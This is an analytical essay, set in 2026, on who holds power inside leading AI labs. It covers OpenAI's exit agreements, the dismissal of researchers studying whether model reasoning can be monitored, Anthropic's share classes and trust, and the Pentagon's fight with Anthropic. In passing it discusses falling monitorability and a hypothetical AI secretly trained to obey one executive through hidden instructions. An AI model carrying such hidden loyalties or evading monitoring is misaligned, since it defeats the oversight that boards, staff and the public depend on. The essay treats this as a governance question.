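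OpenAI set up a mission alignment team in September 2024. The team had seven members when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. At about the same time, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who had publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, warned that "the world is in peril".

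### The price of criticism

Until May 2024, most people who left OpenAI said very little about it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, by the pseudonymous writer aysja (2024), gives the likely reason. Since at least 2017, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. If they refused, it threatened to take back their vested equity, which they had already earned as pay, or to make it impossible to sell. For many, this equity was worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said the shares he was risking made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

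The agreements also restricted organising. The clauses printed in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* forbade former employees to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, founders, suppliers or investors, the people a faction would need to win over. A company that can take back wages it has already paid keeps power over its critics after they resign, when they would otherwise be freest to speak.

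The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the agreements in Vox. A day later, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, added that Altman said OpenAI was changing its exit documents and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Later that month OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise not to criticise it. The policy had lasted for years while each person faced it alone, and OpenAI abandoned it within days of it becoming public.

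Ordinary confidentiality agreements remained, and in June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that these agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details, but they could not legally reveal most of the details that would have persuaded outsiders. The directors who dismissed Altman had similarly lost support by making an accusation without giving the evidence.

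### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of competing labs published a joint petition. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatures soon passed 1,200.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, it asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing all the leading developers together. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) contrasts this statement by lab employees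 with the 2023 call for a pause, which came mostly from outside the leading labs.

Company leaders supported the petition alongside staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it from their official accounts. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, and he discussed the necessary tools with the White House. He wanted the government, rather than any one company, to hold them. Staff and management could agree because the petition made its demand of a third party and placed no immediate burden on the labs. Huxiu reports that some critics suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules because they were losing their lead.

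Meta is the exception. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued on the same day that concentrating control was the greater danger, while its chief scientist signed the petition. But signing it gave the chief scientist no power over what Meta did.

The petition may matter more for what the signatories learned about each other. In Boix and Svolik's account, a ruler's allies hesitate to rebel partly because they cannot tell who would join them. Schulman, by then chief scientist at another lab, Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved. At OpenAI, 394 people signed, and both they and management now know who the signatories are.

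It is hard to tell what the petition has achieved. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats wrote that by late October OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. But the lawmakers discuss the pause in connection with OpenAI's security incidents, and the petition's signatories had requested a joint mechanism, not a pause by one company.

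### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes, and her former colleagues credit her with the term "pacing", which the petition adopted.

Much of Korbak's and Balesni's work concerned monitorability, meaning whether people can follow an AI's written reasoning closely enough to notice when it plans something harmful. Korbak had investigated why monitorability fell in OpenAI's newest models, the Astra family. Balesni was trying to get competing companies to promise not to build systems that nobody could monitor. Both jobs involved sensitive technical information, and Balesni's required him to talk to competitors and other outsiders.

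OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, which it did not publish. It did not link the decision to METR or to the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

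Newspapers have reported more than the company has said. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. Nothing public connects the three researchers with that case, but the arrest may help explain why OpenAI was so worried about secrecy.

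The researchers replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the nonprofit committee that can halt a release. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a model design that is harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their work and that they never knowingly went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Balesni had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

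Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She says the executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The two sides disagree most directly about METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI could object to how he did it without objecting to METR's involvement. The reported Signal chats do not settle the question either, since Greenblatt worked for a different organisation.

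Both accounts could be largely true. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, so someone could have followed normal practice in August and still broken a written policy. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many people who work in security use them routinely. To judge the case, an outsider would need the policies, the dates they took effect and the information the three passed on. OpenAI has not published these, and some of the messages may no longer exist.

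### Whether colleagues will still speak up

Korbak and his co-authors say that the dismissals and the rumours that followed have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang warned employees that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, "you could be next". These people have a grievance, and their account is hard to confirm because frightened employees are unlikely to tell reporters that they are afraid. It is still plausible, because an employee who doesn't know which conduct led to the dismissals will probably avoid anything that resembles it, whatever OpenAI intended.

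The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, called the three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and sent him 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. According to their letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not mention the employees' warning when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

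Those two employees correctly warned the people in charge about a serious risk but could not make them act. Outsiders would depend even more on such employees in a winning project. METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's AI was advancing only because the company gave it internal data, and an evaluator needs staff who are willing to explain the data. If staff stop talking to evaluators, outsiders may not find out how much of the window is left.

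### What the law protects

The three researchers say they were doing authorised work and do not claim to have been whistleblowers, so whistleblower protection laws fit their case poorly.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of the law, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. SB 53, a state law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and tell employees who use it how they are responding. If an employee shows that a report contributed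 to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

The law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who learns of a danger by chance has to rely on the general law. To be protected, covered staff must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or power to investigate. The law does not cover messages to METR, Redwood or a journalist.

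SB 53 would also help little in a dispute over command. Suppose a chief executive had an AI trained to obey him personally and not whoever lawfully held his office. Nobody would have been hurt, and an employee might struggle to show a specific danger of 50 casualties. The employee could report the training to the directors, but they might have no way to check the claim.

### Where the power of technical staff comes from

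Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist, argues that people pay too much attention to chief executives and too little to those who build AI. It attributes the builders' power to supply and demand, citing a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more, and they can change companies easily. In January 2026 three senior researchers left Thinking Machines for OpenAI, which had been arranging the move for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

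Technical staff also know things that executives do not, such as which test results are reliable and which safeguards would fail, and many have direct access to the models. They have public credibility too, because someone who gives up a fortune to issue a warning is hard to dismiss as self-interested. Kokotajlo and Piper relied on little more than that credibility to get OpenAI to change its exit agreements.

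The essay acknowledges that no single employee can stop a release, that leaders control the budgets, and that when people resign in protest "others will take their place, often with similar ideas". Each advantage also has a matching weakness. Skilled employees are often paid in shares, so damaging the company would cost them money. They cannot legally reveal much of what they know, and a company can cancel their access in minutes. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

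The proposed remedy is for staff to organise. They could elect a member of the board or form works councils, the bodies through which employees in some countries advise management. A staff director could have told OpenAI's board in 2023 how employees would react to Sam Altman's firing, but would probably have supported Altman and might have warned him. A majority of employees would choose the representative, and employees who own shares in a lab do not always want what its safety researchers want. Staff representation would therefore make it harder to act against employees' wishes, which would sometimes protect a popular leader.

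### Is a threat to quit still worth anything?

The claim about 100 irreplaceable people is nearly two years old. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. METR thought AI help probably accounted for most of the speed-up it found at Anthropic.

Faster AI progress both weakens and strengthens a threat to quit. AI can take over some of the work of those who leave, so the company recovers sooner, but it also loses more progress with each week of delay.

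| Situation | Weeks of delay | Progress lost per week | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI helped much | 26 | 1 | 26 |
| Delay halves, pace doubles | 13 | 2 | 26 |
| AI covers most of the work, pace doubles | 3 | 2 | 6 |

In the second row, the team has lost no bargaining power. Its threat weakens only when AI shortens the delay by more than it speeds up the lab. That has probably already happened for routine programming, but it may not have happened for people who choose the research direction or understand why a training run is failing.

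Partial automation could even strengthen a few people. If AI does nine-tenths of the research and a hundred specialists do the rest, the lab can't make progress without them. Until AI can do the last tenth as well, they would have far more leverage than the thousand who used to share the work. But a leader could also afford to pay each of a hundred people much more than each of a thousand, so these specialists might be the least inclined to use their leverage against him.

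Safety staff are in a worse position than these figures suggest, because their absence may not delay anything. They depend more on persuading regulators, customers and the public. Automation does not remove this influence. A researcher whose job an AI could do can still testify to Congress, though testimony works only while Congress can still make the company obey.

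## Anthropic's founder share and its trust

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and rewrote its charter to prepare for the sale. The new charter sets out in unusual detail who decides what when insiders disagree. Seven founders together cast a majority of general shareholder votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. The founders and the Trust share a role that at OpenAI belongs to the Foundation, which appoints all of that company's directors.

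### Five classes of share

In most companies, a share carries both a vote and a claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes a share structure that separates the two.

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
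| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Four of the seven directors | None |

The members of the Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Its single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however much new stock Anthropic issues. Without that share, the founders would have few votes. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%.

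An Anthropic founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Anthropic's founders have to agree with each other, whereas at many other founder-controlled technology companies one person often holds the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

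The trust's share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. In practice, the founders elect the other three through the general vote. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Whether the trust controls the board depends on who gives that approval, because the trust may be able to fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority.

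Sources describe the employees' Class E shares differently. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says they carry votes on specified protections. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' shares therefore seem to exist mainly to prevent the founders from overruling the trust without their staff's agreement.

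According to Zinner's figures, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, far more than any founder. Both hold mainly non-voting Class N stock, which probably suits everyone. Amazon and Google develop competing AI, so it would be awkward for them to vote on Anthropic's affairs. Regulators also look harder at an investor that gains influence over a rival. Britain's competition authority examined both partnerships in 2024 and decided not to take either case further. The partners lose little by giving up the vote, since Class N has the same claim on profits as Class A and generally converts to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

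Seven companies, including Google, bought Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. They have no vote on Anthropic's leadership, but five of them already supply it with chips or computing capacity, which gives them another kind of influence. Suppliers' contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But Microsoft helped decide the outcome of OpenAI's 2023 leadership dispute even though it had no vote either.

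### The trust since 2023

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. Its outside lawyers explained it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful and wanted experts in AI and ethics to gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board.

The five original trustees came from global health, charity, defence research and AI safety. One was Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. The only one still serving is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and now chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat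 was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

The trust chose its first director, the technology executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. In February 2026 it gained the right to elect four. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists the trust's choices on the board in early October as Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell's place on the list is inferred by elimination. Narasimhan joined in April. Kreps resigned in May, and by 7 October the trust had not replaced him.

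On this account, the trust's directors were a majority of the board for only a few weeks in the spring. After that they held three of the six filled seats, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust may have had trouble finding someone suitable for the deciding seat, but it made little use of its power by leaving that seat empty for more than four months while the company was redesigning its governance.

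### How the founders decide

A majority of the Founder LLC's seven members decides how to vote the Class F share. Any four of them can therefore control the share, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

Ben Mann left OpenAI with the group that founded Anthropic, has worked at the company since it began in January 2021, and now co-leads its experimental division. But Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that a footnote on page 248 of the filing excludes him from the founders' vote, although a spokesperson said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder. The distinction predates the public offering, since Dario Amodei had spoken of seven co-founders in 2024. The word "founder" carried little legal weight then, but it now determines who controls half the votes. An eighth member would have made 4–4 ties possible, though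 Anthropic may not have considered this.

Each founder can name successors in ranked order, which makes the founders think about succession in advance. The names are confidential, so the public cannot find out whether any founder chose their children, as Musk reportedly suggested doing at OpenAI. Confidentiality might protect a successor from lobbying or threats, but it would add to the confusion in a dispute because investors and staff would not know who was about to receive a seventh of the controlling vote.

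The Class F share expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the LLC for 90 days in a row. Lichtenberg describes this as a count of the founders themselves, which suggests that successors alone could not keep the share in force. If only three founders remained and nobody had replaced the others, the majority needed to control the general vote could fall from four people to two. Ninety days is a sensible grace period for a company coping with deaths or resignations, but if the number of founders fell below three at the start of a five-week dispute, the share would still be in force when the dispute ended.

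The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left.

### A 4–3 split

Suppose four founders, who together own less than a tenth of the company, want to replace one of the three directors whom shareholders elect, and the other three founders want to keep that director. The Founder LLC casts its entire 50.1% of the vote for the candidate the four prefer. The other three founders can vote their own Class A shares against that candidate, and every public shareholder can join them, but together they have at most 49.9%, so the four founders' candidate wins.

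Seven founders can form 35 different majorities of four, so no single founder's support is indispensable. A founder who loses one vote could easily be in the majority on the next, and under selectorate theory this means disloyalty carries little risk. The Amodei siblings are the exception. If Dario and Daniela vote together, they need only two of the other five founders for a majority, while a group that wants to outvote them needs four of those five.

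Winning the general vote gives the four limited control, because it fills only three of the seven board seats. The vote also matters for mergers and changes to the charter, but it does not appoint the chief executive or decide what Claude does. The four would lose their majority if one of them changed their mind.

If the three losers resigned in protest and were not replaced, the LLC would have four members, and any decision would need three votes. The four winners could then split 2–2, so their opponents' departure would make deadlock more likely.

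### A deadlock

The seven founders can deadlock on a yes-or-no vote only if someone is absent or abstains. They can also deadlock when choosing among more than two options. For example, three founders might back one candidate for a board seat while two other candidates get two votes each. No candidate then has the four votes needed to control the Class F share, so its votes follow the public's.

The founders' votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If holders of 60% of the Class A votes support a candidate, that candidate gets 60% of the public's 49.9 points (29.94) and 60% of the founders' 50.1 points (30.06), for a total of 60. The founders' majority therefore has no effect on the result, and investors who normally cannot change the outcome decide it.

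Amazon and Google would have no part in this decision, since their Class N shares do not vote. The founders could still vote their ordinary shares. Anthropic put about 847 million shares, some 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. By the same ratio, the founders' 240 million shares each add up to roughly 10% of the company. About a third of the company's stock cannot vote, so the founders would have around 15% of the Class A vote. But they are divided, so much of that 15% would cancel out. Pension funds, index funds and other large investors would probably settle the question.

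This gives an advantage to whichever founders the market prefers. Suppose one founder is absent, three want to merge with a large customer at a high price, and three think the merger would undermine safety. If the two sides don't trust each other, the merger's supporters can refuse to compromise and let investors choose. Knowing this, the opponents may concede privately to get better terms. But founders who trust each other and all dislike taking orders from Wall Street have a strong reason to settle before anyone else gets a vote, which may be what Anthropic intended.

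### Founders against the trust over the chief executive

If the trust's directors wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei and all seven founders wanted him to stay, the founders' 50.1% would not count, because the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The trust's directors would win 4–3 if the trust had filled all four of its seats and those directors agreed.

If one of the trust's director seats is empty, a vote to remove Amodei as chief executive ties 3–3 and fails. He could hardly break a tie about his own job, but he would not need to. The vacancy therefore protects him more reliably than anything the founders can do with their share.

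The trustees could also try to replace a director who hesitated. But the filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. The trustees can choose and advise directors, but not give them orders. Removing a director for voting against the trustees' wishes on the chief executive would come close to exercising the authority that the filing denies them, and the founders would certainly say so.

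Amodei might keep some influence over Anthropic even if he were dismissed as chief executive. The founders could keep him on the board in one of the three seats they control. Unless his place in the Founder LLC depends on his job, he would also keep one of its seven votes. His sister would still be president, and the new chief executive would have to work with her. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, lost their seats on OpenAI's board within hours.

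If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders could formally overrule the trust with the employees' help. The letter that OpenAI's staff signed against their directors in 2023 had no legal force, but at Anthropic a popular leader and loyal staff would have a lawful way to win. The trustees can remove a chief executive whom the staff have turned against, but they know in advance that the removal of a popular one probably would not last.

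They could act faster. Directors can dismiss someone in an afternoon. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting, and a contested vote in a public company usually takes much longer. In the meantime, the new chief executive could replace security staff and decide who had access to the models. That would hardly matter in an ordinary dispute, because the founders could reverse these changes after winning the vote. But if Anthropic were the winning project and the window were short, the vote might come too late to reverse them.

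Although the founders gave themselves most of the votes, they cannot dismiss Amodei on their own. If six founders wanted to remove him, they could take away his seat on the board, but he would keep his job unless one of the trust's four directors sided with them.

### What the rules leave open

Anthropic's arrangements are much clearer about elections than about decisions on AI. Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told him he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. By contrast, OpenAI's safety committee has a written power to halt a release, whatever its weaknesses.

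Delaware law fills part of the gap by giving a company's directors general authority over its business. Anthropic's board could forbid a release if it knew about the danger in time. In practice, executives and staff would decide first, and the directors would have to find out and object. The trust has even less direct control, because it would have to persuade or replace its directors.

The charter in force in October required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. loops presumes that this was meant to give the trust's directors a chance to prevent those actions. The warning would help if executives planned to hand Claude to another company. The requirement would probably not apply if they kept the model and used it in secret, which is what a chief executive who wanted to take power would do.

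Shareholder votes also cannot determine whom the AI should obey. As of January 2026, Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the final say on safety to the company's official decision-making processes, not to any named person. This is safer than naming someone, but in a dispute between the founders and the trust, each side would claim to be the official process. Either Claude or someone with access credentials would then have to interpret the charter.

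The trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, neither of which was public in early October, could change how all these rules work. loops thought the voting agreement might commit the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The certificate of incorporation allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. It contained no way for shareholders to override the trustees, so loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

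### Whether the design spreads power or concentrates it

The founders wanted extra votes partly to protect themselves from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which first reported the plan in August. A public company that delays a profitable model for safety reasons can expect some of its shareholders to demand new directors. At Anthropic, those shareholders cannot elect them. The company also justifies the extra votes by calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

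The division of power between founders and trustees is a better reason to think one person won't take command than the founders' personal qualities are. No founder controls the company alone. The founders cannot elect most of the board, and the trustees cannot run the business or profit from it. Anyone who wanted to take command lawfully would have to win over people who got their positions in different ways and want different things.

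Critics reply that these people are less independent of each other than they look. The founders helped to select the first trustees, and those trustees and their successors chose the rest. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' influence has presumably faded as four of the original five left, and Bernanke does not depend on Anthropic's approval for his reputation or income. But people who choose their own successors tend to choose colleagues they expect to get on with, and a trustee who wanted to oppose the founders would need two or three others to join.

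*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written well before the public offering, argues that Anthropic kept the trust agreement private because the details would make the trust look weak. Companies keep many harmless contracts private, so the secrecy doesn't prove this. The filing confirms that the trust elects a majority of the directors, which answers part of the criticism. But if the founders and employees can overrule the trust, the critics were right to ask what it could do against determined insiders.

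Mowshowitz also objects that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Unlike Christiano, a former trustee, none of the current trustees is known mainly for work on controlling AI. This may not be a serious loss in a dispute over command, since Bernanke has run a powerful institution under political pressure and Fontaine knows how governments behave in a crisis. But neither could examine a model for hidden instructions that made it loyal to one executive. They would first have to suspect something, and then they would need an outside evaluator or technical staff who answered to them.

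The claim that founder control frees Anthropic from financial pressure is also only partly true. The company has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, and Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of this is due in the year ending September 2027. The public offering and private sale brought in about $117 billion after costs, enough to cover that year's payments but only a small part of the total. Shareholders cannot remove founders who slow the company down for safety, but suppliers could stop providing computing power if Anthropic could no longer pay for it.

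## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and plans for a government project

Anthropic's charter sets out whose decision stands when founders, trustees and shareholders disagree, but it protects none of them from the US government. In 2026 the government cut Anthropic off from defence work after threatening to make it supply its AI on the government's terms. The dispute began over two restrictions in a contract and became an argument about whether a developer's influence over its own AI endangers the state that uses it.

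### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records these undisputed facts.

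In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

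The restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. Officials still thought the company wanted a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, an officer in the middle of an operation might have had to wait for the company to respond, so the Pentagon's objection is understandable.

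Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

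### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

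The two threats seem contradictory, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable, but they make more sense as threats for different circumstances. Excluding a supplier does the Pentagon little harm when others can replace it, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. If Anthropic had been the winning project, with AI far beyond anyone else's, excluding it would have hurt the Pentagon most, so compulsion would have been the only threat worth making.

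Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and forbade every military contractor to do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

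Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI's managers had taken the work. If one lab's refusal only moves a contract to a competitor, staff who dislike the contract have to organise across companies, as the signatories of the pacing petition did that summer.

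### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. A federal district court in California heard the challenge under section 3252, a law on defence purchasing. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, because Congress had given that court sole authority over such cases.

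| | California district court | D.C. Circuit panel |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

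Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, 27 days after the president's order, and ruled in August that they were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The department had worked with the same two restrictions for two years without calling them a security problem. Michael wrote the department's four-page justification three days after Hegseth had announced the conclusion, and cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to consider the company dangerous. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

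In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of managing military purchases during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld Anthropic's exclusion. They accepted that the company's campaigning on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had acted because of the contract.

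Both courts could be partly right about the motive, because they were judging different measures. A company's refusal to accept a contract term is enough reason to stop buying from it, but does not explain why the defence secretary would forbid thousands of other companies to deal with it, or announce this on social media before anyone had written an assessment. Lin was ruling on that wider ban as well as on the designation, and her explanation accounts for the ban better than the refusal does.

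On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges sitting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it agrees, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, and Lin's ruling against the other measures also stands.

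### When influence over a model counts as a risk

The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to delivered models, the government argued instead that the company might secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a future version. The government's lawyer told the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

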